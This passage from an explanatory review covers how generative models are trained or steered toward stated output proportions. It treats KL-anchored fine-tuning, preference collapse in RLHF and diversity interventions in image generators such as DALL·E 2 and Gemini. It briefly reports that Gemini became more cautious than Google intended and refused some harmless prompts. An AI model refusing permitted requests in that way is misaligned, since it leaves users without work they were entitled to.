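The closest distribution that reaches 50% keeps the original mix of women, mix of men, and way of writing sentences. Any other way of reaching 50% has a higher KL divergence from the original. For example, if half of the women in the original biographies are athletes and a model reaches the target by making every woman an athlete, its divergence is 0.86 nats.

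The method therefore combines two anchors, as Jiang and colleagues' method does: the stated average for the share of women, and the original model for everything else. But the distribution keeps the original proportions only within each group, so the overall proportions can still change in ways nobody asked for. If 30% of the men and 10% of the women in the original biographies are over 60, then raising the share of women from 10% to 50% lowers the overall share of people over 60 from 28% to 20%.

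When many requirements overlap, nobody can find the λs by hand, so Khalifa and colleagues draw a large batch of texts from the original model, weight each text by its exponential factor, and adjust the λs until the weighted averages are close to the target.

The formula then gives the relative probability of any two texts, but no practical way to generate one, so the researchers train a new model on weighted samples. They first draw texts from the original model and weight each in proportion to p(y) divided by the model's probability of generating it. Whenever the new model gets closer to p than the model they are sampling from, they switch to sampling from the new one. This resembles reweighting a dataset, except that the supply of samples is endless and later batches contain more of the rare texts.

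They tested the method on a GPT-2 model that had learned to write biographies from Wikipedia. The table shows three of their six experiments.

| Experiment | Requirement | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average | Women | 7.4% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Four averages at once | Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |
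| Mixed requirements | Women | 7.4% | 28.8% | 50% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 100% |

Every share moved toward its target, but the share of women stayed well below half, and science reached only 20% against a target of 40%. Part of the shortfall may come from step 3, where the researchers stopped adjusting the λs once the squared error fell below 0.01. That threshold lets a single share miss by up to ten points. Science missed by twenty points, so at least some of the shortfall comes from training.

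The method did better in a comparison with the ordinary reward and KL penalty used in early RLHF work by Ziegler and colleagues. Khalifa and colleagues trained models to write very positive text and sampled 10,000 texts from each. With the ordinary penalty, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times, and another appeared 3,560 times. The examples they print from their own method each appeared once. At the optimum of the penalised objective, texts with equal rewards should keep the relative probabilities they had under the original model, so a training run that produced this much repetition had evidently ended far from that optimum.

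Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, solve the same problem for models with up to nine billion parameters and for hundreds of requirements at once. Their applications include protein design, where models produce some structures more or less often than nature does. One of their two methods, which computes the λs first and then uses them as a reward, could not handle more than about 30 requirements in their simulations.

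Their other method doesn't use the λs and worked with up to 1,000 requirements. It adds the squared gap between the actual and target averages to a weighted KL penalty. The optimum balances these two terms, so it falls short of the target. In the biography example, the optimum is 41% women with a KL weight of 0.1 and 49% with a weight of 0.01.

### Training an image model toward stated proportions

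In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues train toward stated proportions without computing the probability of any picture. They generate a batch of pictures for a prompt such as "a photo of the face of an accountant, a person", and a classifier estimates whether each face is a man's or a woman's. They then draw a set of labels at random from the target distribution and assign one to each picture so that the labels differ as little as possible overall from the classifier's estimates. This is an optimal transport problem.

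Suppose a batch has 20 men and 4 women, and the random draw gives 12 labels of each kind. The 4 women keep their label, and so do 12 of the men. The other 8 men, whose faces the classifier scores as most like women's, get the label "woman". Averaging over many draws gives each picture a probable label and a confidence. The alignment loss then pushes each picture toward its label, but only if the confidence meets a threshold, which is 0.8 for gender.

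Other losses limit what else can change. A frozen copy of the original model generates a picture from the same random noise as the model being trained, and training penalises differences between the two pictures, measured with the image models CLIP and DINO. In the gender experiment, this penalty has its full weight if the original picture already shows the assigned gender. If the gender has to change, the weight drops to a fifth outside the face and a twenty-fifth on the face. Because the alignment loss can distort faces, a further loss pulls each generated face toward the most similar one in a set of real photographs. The original model is therefore a second anchor here too, but the penalty compares individual pictures instead of using KL divergence.

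Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They measured bias as the average gap between each pair of groups' shares, which is zero when all groups are equally common.

| Training target | Gender | Race | Combinations of gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Even by gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Even by race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
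| Even by gender and race together | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A gender gap of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17, and a gap of 0.16 to 58 to 42. The second gap is closer to balance than it looks, because with 160 pictures per prompt, even a perfectly balanced model would show an average gap of about 0.06 by chance.

The target also affected attributes it did not cover. Balancing race alone slightly widened the gender gap. Balancing gender and race together lowered the share of people aged 40 or older from 20% to 15%.

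In another experiment, the researchers added an age target of 75% under 40 and 25% older, and the average share of older people was 24.8%. They applied this target within each combination of gender and race, so that the model could not meet it by drawing, say, young white women and old Black men. The gender and race results were as good as before. But they used the same age target for every occupation. The original model drew senators only as older people, while under the new target three in four senators would be under 40, although few real senators are.

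The classifier is a weak point because training rewards whatever it accepts. Shen and colleagues evaluated with separately trained classifiers, but this did not fully solve the problem. When they fine-tuned the network that produces the image, the classifier labeled some pictures as one gender when people saw the other. They recommend changing the part of the model that interprets the prompt instead. The improvement was also smaller on 40 prompts from real captions with varied styles and settings, where the racial gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

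Luan and colleagues describe later work by Miao and colleagues, who fine-tune diffusion models using reinforcement learning with a reward for diversity. Smith and colleagues mention a 2026 method for fine-tuning diffusion models, by Khalafi and colleagues, that closely resembles their own squared-gap method. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues address a related problem, which is that reinforcement learning improves image quality but makes the images increasingly alike. They attribute part of this problem to rewards that score each image separately.

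Other methods don't change the model's weights, so the target can change from one request to the next. Luan and colleagues jointly adjust the denoising of a batch of images until the batch has the target proportions. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) adjusts the model's internal representation of the prompt during generation.

### Matching the spread of human opinion

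For questions of taste or opinion, one natural target is the spread of views among people. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that ordinary RLHF generally misses this target even if its reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

Suppose 51% of people prefer reply A to reply B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a perfect reward model satisfies exp(r_A − r_B) = 51/49, so the two rewards differ by only 0.04. A model that mirrored people's preferences would choose A over B 51% of the time. A model trained only to maximise reward would always choose A. With the usual KL penalty, the odds of A against B at the optimum are

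(odds under the reference) × (51/49)^(1/β)

The table gives the resulting share for reply A.

| Share for A under the reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 36% |

The model reproduces the 51/49 split only with an even reference and a β of 1. If the reference is uneven, a model trained at a β of 1 ends up almost as uneven as the reference. Lowering β reduces the reference's influence but also exaggerates the majority's preference. With an even reference and a β of 0.01, a gap of two percentage points among people becomes a gap of 96 points in the model.

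Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference gives nearly all its probability to one reply and the preferences of people who favor the other have almost no effect on the trained model. They prove that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias. In their experiments, the reference often gave nearly all its probability to one reply in a randomly generated pair. They suspect reply length is responsible, since each extra token lowers a reply's probability.

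They replace the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that training maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y). The optimum is then π(y) = exp(r(y))/Z, which reproduces the 51/49 split. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with a β of 1 and a reference that gives every possible string of tokens the same probability. But almost all of those strings are nonsense, and a reward model trained on real replies may not score nonsense reliably. The small model OPT-1.3B produced unreadable text when trained this way. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF.

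The researchers therefore brought the reference model back as a filter. Text to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability gets the reward for variety, and the rest gets the usual KL penalty. As in the biography experiment, the stated target covers one aspect of the output and an earlier model keeps the language natural.

To evaluate the method, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies and measured the KL divergence between how the model and the reward model split probability within each pair. The average fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Despite the improvement, 1.57 is still far from a match, since a model would get about that score by giving 99% of its probability to a reply that only 20% of people prefer. The Llama model's average reply also grew from 108 tokens to 254.

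A deeper problem is that the target assigns probability to individual replies when it should assign it to opinions. Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion and there are four possible replies. Three recommend coffee in different words, one recommends tea, and people like all four equally. Preference matching then recommends coffee 75% of the time, only because more of the replies suggest it. Xiao and colleagues also limit their target to questions without a single correct answer. If a tenth of people preferred a wrong answer to a factual question, the model should not give that answer a tenth of the time.

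### A target that treats good answers alike

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same closed-form optimum to explain why reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety. They find that under common settings, even a model that solved the usual objective perfectly would not give a high probability to every high-reward answer. A small β turns slight differences in reward into large differences in probability, and answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had under the reference. On this view, the optimum itself is concentrated on a few answers, so a better training algorithm can't fix the collapse.

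They propose changing the target so that all good answers become equally likely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a reward threshold for a good answer and finds the good answer z that is most likely under the reference. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards. Every good answer y receives a new reward:

R(z) + β · ln( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) )

Putting this into the closed-form optimum cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer ends up with the same probability as z. The required change is often small. With β = 0.01, if z has 50% probability under the reference and another correct answer has 0.5%, the rarer answer needs only 0.046 extra reward.

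GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this on a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, asking it to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned the full reward if it was formatted correctly. With the usual penalty, all but one run collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favored. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often, and the answers were just as likely to be correct.

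The closed-form optimum explains why ordinary training would not even out the two numbers. But with equal rewards it keeps the original ratio at any β, so it does not explain why runs lost one number almost entirely, or why a few apparently settled on 2. *Beyond Mode Collapse* offers an explanation that fits those runs better, namely that training reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and stops exploring. The paper's remedy also uses an explicit target, built from each group of sampled answers.

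MARA's answers to open-ended questions averaged 1.45 on a separate reward model with a reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward-KL penalty, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 for two standard algorithms. The standard errors were about 0.1. With the forward penalty, MARA also gave more distinct kinds of answer per question, 4.6 compared with about 3.9. But on a measure of variety in meaning, all the trained models scored lower than the original. In drug design, MARA found about 4% to 12% more high-reward molecules on average than a leading method, but the results overlapped in several comparisons.

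MARA weakens one protection that the reference used to give. Among answers that pass the threshold, the target no longer depends on how unlikely an answer was under the original model. If a reward model wrongly passes gibberish, the target makes that gibberish as likely as the best answer. The token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found in their search for reward errors had a log-probability of about −1,340, and with β at 0.01 MARA could add more than 10 to the reward of such a sequence. Training can only reinforce answers the model produces, so this is less likely in practice. Still, the method seems safest where a rule can check the answers.

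Other researchers have chosen different targets. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads training toward probabilities proportional to the rewards. A KL penalty is then needed only to keep the model near the reference, not to prevent collapse. *SAGE* keeps the penalty but reshapes the reference to encourage less common lines of reasoning where several look plausible.

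These targets can differ considerably. If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, preference matching makes the first 2.7 times as likely as the second, the proportional target makes it twice as likely, and MARA makes the two equally likely if both count as good.

### The objection that a stated target is arbitrary

A developer who sets a target of 50% may have no source to cite for it, unlike one who anchors to labour statistics and can cite a survey. Researchers usually default to equal shares for all groups, often without much argument. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, for example, mainly uses equal shares, although its method accepts any target.

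Equal shares also depend on how the groups are defined. Shen and colleagues merged seven racial categories into four because their classifiers had trouble telling some of them apart. They combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group and East and Southeast Asian people into another, and kept Black and Indian people as separate groups. Equal shares for these four groups set the target for Black people at 25% of the people in the pictures, whereas equal shares for the original seven would set it at 14%.

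Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, accept that people can reasonably disagree about the right target, and do not claim to know it. Their system rewrites prompts to match a target the user chooses and records that target and any sources behind it. They argue that other methods also have a target but leave it implicit, so critics cannot easily examine or challenge it.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A developer who anchored to the distribution of the biography model, which wrote about women 7.4% of the time, would also have been choosing a figure, but without having to defend it. If the developer states a target of 50%, a critic can ask why it isn't 40%, and anyone with access to the model can measure how close its outputs come. A critic could also object to particular uses, such as applying a modern target to a historical scene.

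But stating a target doesn't always make it checkable. Nizam and Davis take some targets from official statistics, which use categories of race and ethnicity. Nobody can reliably read those categories from a generated face, so they measure skin tone instead. For these targets, they can report only whether skin tones shifted in the expected direction. They calculate an exact error only when the target specifies skin tones. Their system also offers a "demographically neutral" setting, which by default gives each of six skin types an equal share. Calling this setting "neutral" makes it harder to see that an equal split is as much a choice as any other target.

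## Image generators: what happened when targets met real prompts

Researchers usually test a stated target on a list of occupations. People can type anything into a public image generator, so its developer also has to decide which requests the target applies to. Shen and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they used one age target for every occupation, including senators. OpenAI in 2022 and Google in 2024 described their attempts to diversify the people in their products' pictures, and Google's attempt failed publicly.

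The bias that developers wanted to correct was real. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* reports that a 2023 Bloomberg analysis found that Stable Diffusion drew a woman in only 7% of its pictures of doctors, although 39% of US doctors are women. Even a target matching the existing workforce would have raised that share more than fivefold.

### DALL·E 2 and the world's population

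In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied to prompts, such as "firefighter", that described a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after OpenAI applied it.

That test does not measure how closely the images match the stated benchmark. About six in ten people live in Asia, so a generator that matched the world's population would draw mostly Asian firefighters. Users could easily see diverse backgrounds in pictures with quite different proportions. OpenAI published neither target shares nor counts of who appeared. The twelvefold figure also leaves out the starting point, so it would fit a rise from 1% of users to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

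OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". That suggests a change to the product around the model, unlike the company's earlier reweighting of DALL·E 2's training data. The technique could have been editing prompts, choosing among several finished pictures, or something else.

### Gemini and its two stated causes

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and stopped it from producing pictures of people about three weeks later. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that users had posted Gemini images showing the US Founding Fathers, other colonial figures and the pope as people of color, and that some users complained they could not get a picture of a white person at all.

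In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the feature's failures. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Only the first cause concerns a target distribution, though the second may account for some of the refusals.

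Raghavan also said that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a range of people. He said that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said that Google designed its image generation to reflect its "global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts. Google's users are a different population from OpenAI's benchmark, since not everyone in the world uses Google's products. Google did not publish target shares either.

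"Tuning" could refer to further training, to instructions given to the model, or to both. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app is separate from the underlying models, and that the feature was built on one of them, Imagen 2. Google's later tests suggest that Imagen 2 did not produce the range of people on its own. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on the next model, includes results for Imagen 2 on 140 professions. In 71% of the pictures, the person had one of the three lightest skin tones on the ten-point Monk scale, and the share with the two darkest rounded to zero. A model with those defaults seems unlikely to draw a diverse group of Founding Fathers unless another part of the product directs it to, although Google may not have tested exactly the version that Gemini used.

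Outside accounts often point to prompt rewriting as a cause. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, describe such failures as a result of diversity instructions in the prompt. In the newsletter article *ChatGPT image bias*, Popular AI (2026) says that automatic rewriting can introduce details the user never asked for. OpenAI has confirmed that it rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3, but neither company's post gives this as the mechanism for DALL·E 2 or Gemini.

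The two cases therefore provide evidence about choosing a target, but little about how training penalties behave. But a penalty toward the same target would have had the same fault, and would probably have been harder to reverse, because a company can switch off an editing rule in an afternoon but has to retrain or replace a model whose weights have changed.

### Overall targets and per-prompt targets

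A target such as "half women" is incomplete until the developer says which pictures it covers. If P(x) is the share of requests that use prompt x, the overall share of women is

P(woman) = Σ P(x) · P(woman | x)

Many different sets of per-prompt shares give the same total. The table compares three invented generators on four prompts that users send equally often. Two of the prompts leave gender open. The other two determine it, because every pope has been a man and the six original programmers of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, were all women (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*).

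| Prompt | Stereotyped | Half in every prompt | Target depends on prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | 100% women | 50% | 50% |
| An engineer | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| A pope | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| An original ENIAC programmer | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three generators meet an overall target of 50% women. The first never draws a male nurse or a female engineer. The second fixes that but draws half the popes as women and half the ENIAC programmers as men. The overall share also depends on what people ask for. If users sent three times as many nurse prompts, the first generator's share would rise to 67% women without any change in the generator.

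Errors are more visible in pictures of groups. If a generator chose the gender of each of five Founding Fathers by a coin toss, only one picture in 32 would show five men.

Google's failure with historical figures was of the second kind. The company had a target for prompts that leave a trait open and applied it to prompts that settle the trait. The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to which kind it is. OpenAI's stated condition in 2022 was that the prompt specified no race or gender, and "a pope" meets that condition just as "a firefighter" does. A system has to know something about popes to treat the two differently. (OpenAI did not say how its technique handled such cases.)

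On general prompts about people, the share of pictures that looked masculine fell only from 67.3% with Imagen 2 to 62.5% with Imagen 3, but the share of prompts for which every picture showed the same gender fell from 50% to 15.5%. The overall gender split can therefore stay nearly the same while the pictures for each prompt become much more varied in gender.

Many prompts fall between these two kinds. "A surgeon in 1950" makes a man much more likely without ruling out a woman, and "a teacher in Lagos" implies a lot about race without naming one. A developer who only sorts prompts into open and settled will give these prompts either too much variety or too little. Each prompt needs its own target, but for most prompts nobody has collected the figures to set one.

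### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Wan and colleagues measured how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy when the prompt describes a historical group. They assembled 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case lists an event, a type of participant, which groups took part, and which group was the largest.

To build the cases, GPT-4o proposed events and participants across different periods and cultures, a search collected relevant passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o used those passages to label the groups. Two people then checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

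The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the participants' faces, with and without a diversity instruction. The FairFace classifier assigned each face to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders. Their main accuracy measure was the share of possible groups that a picture correctly included or left out. Choosing at random whether to include each group, with equal odds, would score 50% on average. They also measured excess diversity, which is the number of groups in the picture minus the number who took part, divided by the number of possible groups.

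The table shows the results for DALL·E 3 with an instruction that people of any gender or race can hold the role. The last three rows keep that instruction and add a possible remedy.

| Prompt | Accuracy, race | Excess diversity, race | Accuracy, gender | Excess diversity, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
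| With step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 23.5% | 71.8% | 22.6% |
| With facts a language model recalls | 60.9% | 26.3% | 78.1% | 10.4% |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

With the plain prompt, DALL·E 3 got an average of 4.5 of the seven racial groups right. Adding a diversity instruction lowered that to 3.9, and a second diversity instruction had a similar effect on race. Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy, perhaps because it follows instructions less closely. For gender, the paper reports identical scores for the two image models on all four of its measures under the second instruction, which looks like a copying error.

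Wan and colleagues report an 11% fall in accuracy and a 182% rise in divergence from the real level of diversity. The fall in accuracy is relative and corresponds to about eight percentage points. The 182% is the average of a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for gender, where divergence had started very low.

The instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of the cases. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases but did not fall in the other 36.2%.

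Even with plain prompts, which didn't ask for diversity, DALL·E 3's pictures contained about 1.3 more racial groups than the history supported. Some of that excess may come from FairFace misclassifying faces, and some from OpenAI's own prompt rewriting. If the rewriting contributed, the plain prompts didn't really test an uncorrected system.

The remedy is to add facts about who took part in the event to the image prompt. A language model supplies these facts, either from memory or from Wikipedia passages. With Wikipedia, the images were more accurate on race than those from the plain prompt. Asking the language model to reason step by step was less reliable. It could correctly identify that only men had taken part, then plan to include women because of the diversity instruction.

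These scores probably overstate how well the Wikipedia method works. It uses the same search procedure that produced the answer key, and GPT-4o interprets the passages both times, so part of the improvement may come from getting the same answer twice from the same documents. A mistake in an article would affect both the picture and the answer key.

The method also makes images less diverse in exchange for accuracy, because it removes groups that the history does not support, as intended for a historical scene. But all 756 cases concern historical events, so the experiment does not show what a lookup would do with a prompt like "a firefighter". It might leave the images varied, or the language model might find a page about the demographics of firefighters and reproduce those, which would replace a stated target with a data anchor. Lookups also add cost and need an image model that can follow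 long prompts. Stable Diffusion could not follow them and produced meaningless images.

### Proportions across intersecting groups

Single-trait targets can also miss errors in how traits combine. Suppose half of the chief executives a generator draws are women and half are Black, but all the women are white. The generator meets both targets exactly and never draws a Black woman as a chief executive.

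Jung and colleagues adapt a measure from image search to catch this. It is called multi-group proportional representation, or MPR:

MPR = max over c of | average of c over the generated pictures − average of c over the reference |

Each c is a function of a person's traits, such as a yes-or-no question about whether the person is an older Black woman. MPR is the largest gap between the pictures and the reference on any question in a chosen set, so zero means that they match on every question. The developer controls the detail by limiting how many traits a question can combine. Some limit is necessary because 27 traits can define more than seven billion combinations, and checking them all would take billions of pictures.

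Methods designed for gender alone did less to reduce MPR when it was measured across gender, age and race together. Across several professions, the original model's MPR averaged 1.18 for gender and 1.89 for the three combined. FairDiffusion, one such method, reduced the gender figure to 0.27 but the combined figure only to 1.32.

Jung and colleagues then trained a model to reduce MPR directly. Correcting only the largest gap at each step worked poorly because the model could improve on gender, then lose that gain while improving on race. Their method therefore stores recent pictures and the questions that exposed the largest gaps, and trains against all of them together. As in the work by Shen and colleagues, a penalty for moving away from the original model's pictures protects image quality. Training brought MPR to 0.08 for gender and 0.25 for the three traits together, and the pictures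 matched their prompts almost as well as before.

The reference can change with the prompt, which in principle deals with the conditioning problem. For a prompt about an athlete at the 2022 men's football World Cup, the reference would contain only men. Jung and colleagues tried this with the prompt "a photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC", using the top 100 Google Images results as the reference.

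| Generator | MPR against an even split | MPR against search results |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Stable Diffusion drew mostly men, so the uncorrected model's output was historically inaccurate too. FairDiffusion's even split was also wrong, but it was much closer to the search results. The crude correction helped here because the stereotype misstated the facts more badly, though Gemini's critics were right that a correction can also misstate them.

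The search results were also an imperfect reference. FairDiffusion's pictures were almost evenly split between men and women, so a reference containing only women would have given a larger gap than 0.32. Some of the search results must have shown men, or the classifier must have labelled them as men. Jung and colleagues say that choosing the reference is a main challenge for their method. They suggest census figures, labour statistics or a deliberately balanced set of faces, but MPR provides no basis for choosing among these.

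### What the companies have measured

After the Gemini episode, Google published figures for Imagen 3, which it has since replaced. On the 140 professions, 36% of the people whose gender was clear looked like women, up from 30% for Imagen 2. Of those women, 86% looked under 35, compared with 60% of the men. For groups whose membership is fixed by history or culture, Google gave no score and said only that the model behaved as users would expect.

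OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) scored open and settled prompts separately. The open prompts included "a happy person" and "a doctor". The settled ones included "the founding fathers", for which OpenAI expected no variation. The table shows the results for open prompts about one person and, in the last row, for settled prompts.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
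| Men | 86% | 79% |
| People who looked white | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Settled prompts drawn as expected | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o did better both on prompts that settle a trait and on prompts that leave it open, so a developer can get more variety on open prompts without accepting more historical errors. OpenAI considered its test of settled prompts saturated but did not say how many prompts the test contained. It reported no results for prompts that only partly settle a trait.

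The gender results still resemble the stereotyped generator in the earlier example. OpenAI measured balance with Shannon entropy, scaled so that 0 means one group only and 1 means equal shares. A 79-to-21 split has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27 for GPT-4o, which is about what a 95-to-5 split gives. OpenAI probably calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. So individual prompts were much more one-sided than the overall split, and more than half of them produced a single gender in all 20 tries.

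OpenAI wrote that its data does not imply a single "correct" balance, and that its choices may not match the population of any particular region. It hopes eventually to adapt pictures to each user's location, a very different target from the world's population, which was its benchmark in 2022. But it also said it would treat higher entropy as progress, and entropy is highest when every group has an equal share. OpenAI does not expect its results to reach either extreme of this measure, but a team that keeps trying to raise entropy is working toward equal shares, even if nobody chose them as the target.

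The companies' documents for newer image models contain no comparable figures:

- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports human preferences for qualities such as text rendering, editing and infographics.
- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) does the same. The model scored 1079 for overall preference with its search and thinking features on, against 1047 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, on a scale built from side-by-side comparisons.
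- OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers attempts to get prohibited pictures, biological risks and watermarking. Of 3,112 attempts, 99.1% ended safely.
- OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers similar ground and adds a cybersecurity test. Prohibited pictures got through in 1.09% of attempts with the model's main version, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0.

None of the four documents gives the share of women or of any racial group, or a score for historically settled prompts. Both of Google's cards describe the models as suited to "historically accurate scenes", but their factuality scores are for infographics and educational images. The companies may still test representation internally. Outsiders can no longer compare a new model with GPT-4o's 79% share of men or its 97% score on historically settled prompts, and they cannot tell from these documents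 what target, if any, the companies now use.

### What current generators draw

In an independent audit, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people looked white. Google's model produced more women than men, while OpenAI's produced more men.

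These results are very far from the benchmarks the two companies once gave, the world's population and a global user base. But they don't show that the companies' earlier corrections have stopped working. Balestri used the developer APIs, so a correction that exists only in the consumer apps would not appear. The results also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure of 67% white for GPT-4o, which came from different prompts and a different way of classifying people.

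Users still make the opposite complaint too. The Popular AI article, from November 2026, describes users who specify the people in a scene and find that ChatGPT has changed them. It draws on evidence from several generations of image tools and acknowledges that the cause can't be determined from a bad picture alone. For current models, the evidence that the defaults are skewed is much stronger than the evidence that corrections still distort specific requests, partly because auditors have counted skewed defaults but nobody has published a count of distorted requests.

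A target for race and gender also leaves all other traits, including attractiveness, unconstrained. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators with prompts that specified race or nationality, sex and occupation but never mentioned looks. Twenty-three of the generators had enough rated pictures to compare with photographs of real people, and human raters found the faces from all 23 more attractive. In every generator, automated scores on the two main measures were higher when the prompt specified a white person than when it specified a Black person. The gap was about twice as large as in photographs. A generator could therefore produce each race in the intended proportion and still make people of some races look more attractive than others.

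The study also gives reason to be cautious about automated scores like those Google and OpenAI reported for Imagen 3 and GPT-4o. Across three versions of Midjourney, the attractiveness gap between generated and real faces shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations on the automated measures, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale when people rated the faces.

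## Who chooses the anchor

Google decided on its own which population Gemini's pictures should resemble, and most people learned of this only when the pictures went wrong. Many anchors get even less attention because the people who choose them don't see that they are making a choice.

### Engineers and the nearest checkpoint

Engineers who keep the usual anchor, a copy of the starting model, do so for technical reasons. Those reasons are unrelated to how often the starting model describes a chief executive as a man, but the trained model inherits that proportion too. Engineers make the same kind of choice when they pick the reference collection for a quality filter.

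Somebody has to set a default, and engineers can at least measure its effects. But their choice also applies to people who had no part in it. A team that fine-tunes an open model and the team's customers all inherit the proportions left by another company's training. Even large customers may add nothing of their own. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, quotes the US government's statement that the models on its USAi platform have no guardrails beyond those of the companies that supply them.

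### Annotators and the limits of their comparisons

Annotators influence the result through the reward, but the reward model is usually trained as if one person had made all their comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much people can lose when they disagree.

They assume that each person values each reply somewhere between 0 and 1. The probability that a person picks reply x over reply y is σ(s·(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the person's value for a reply and s is how closely choices follow values. The paper calls s β, but it is unrelated to penalty strength. With s at 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

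The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any allowed policy could give people to the average value that the method's policy gives them. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, while a distortion of 5 means that people could end up with a fifth of the average value that was possible.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison, because single comparisons record poorly how much people care. Suppose 10% of people value reply A at 1 and all other replies at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and the other replies at 0.044. With s at 5, every reply, including A, wins half of its comparisons. The data look like coin tosses, so no method can tell that A is better, although its average value is 0.10 and that of the others is 0.04.

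The next table gives the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove, calculated for two values of s. The first row assumes one comparison per person and a large number of possible replies. The last row covers Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons.

| Bound on distortion | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
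| No method can guarantee less than | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| RLHF without a KL limit, at most | 6.4 | 25 |
| NLHF with or without a KL limit, at most | 2.5 | 5.0 |

RLHF has no comparable guarantee once a KL limit keeps the policy near a reference model. Its worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with s, and is unbounded if the two replies in a pair are drawn in a correlated way. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

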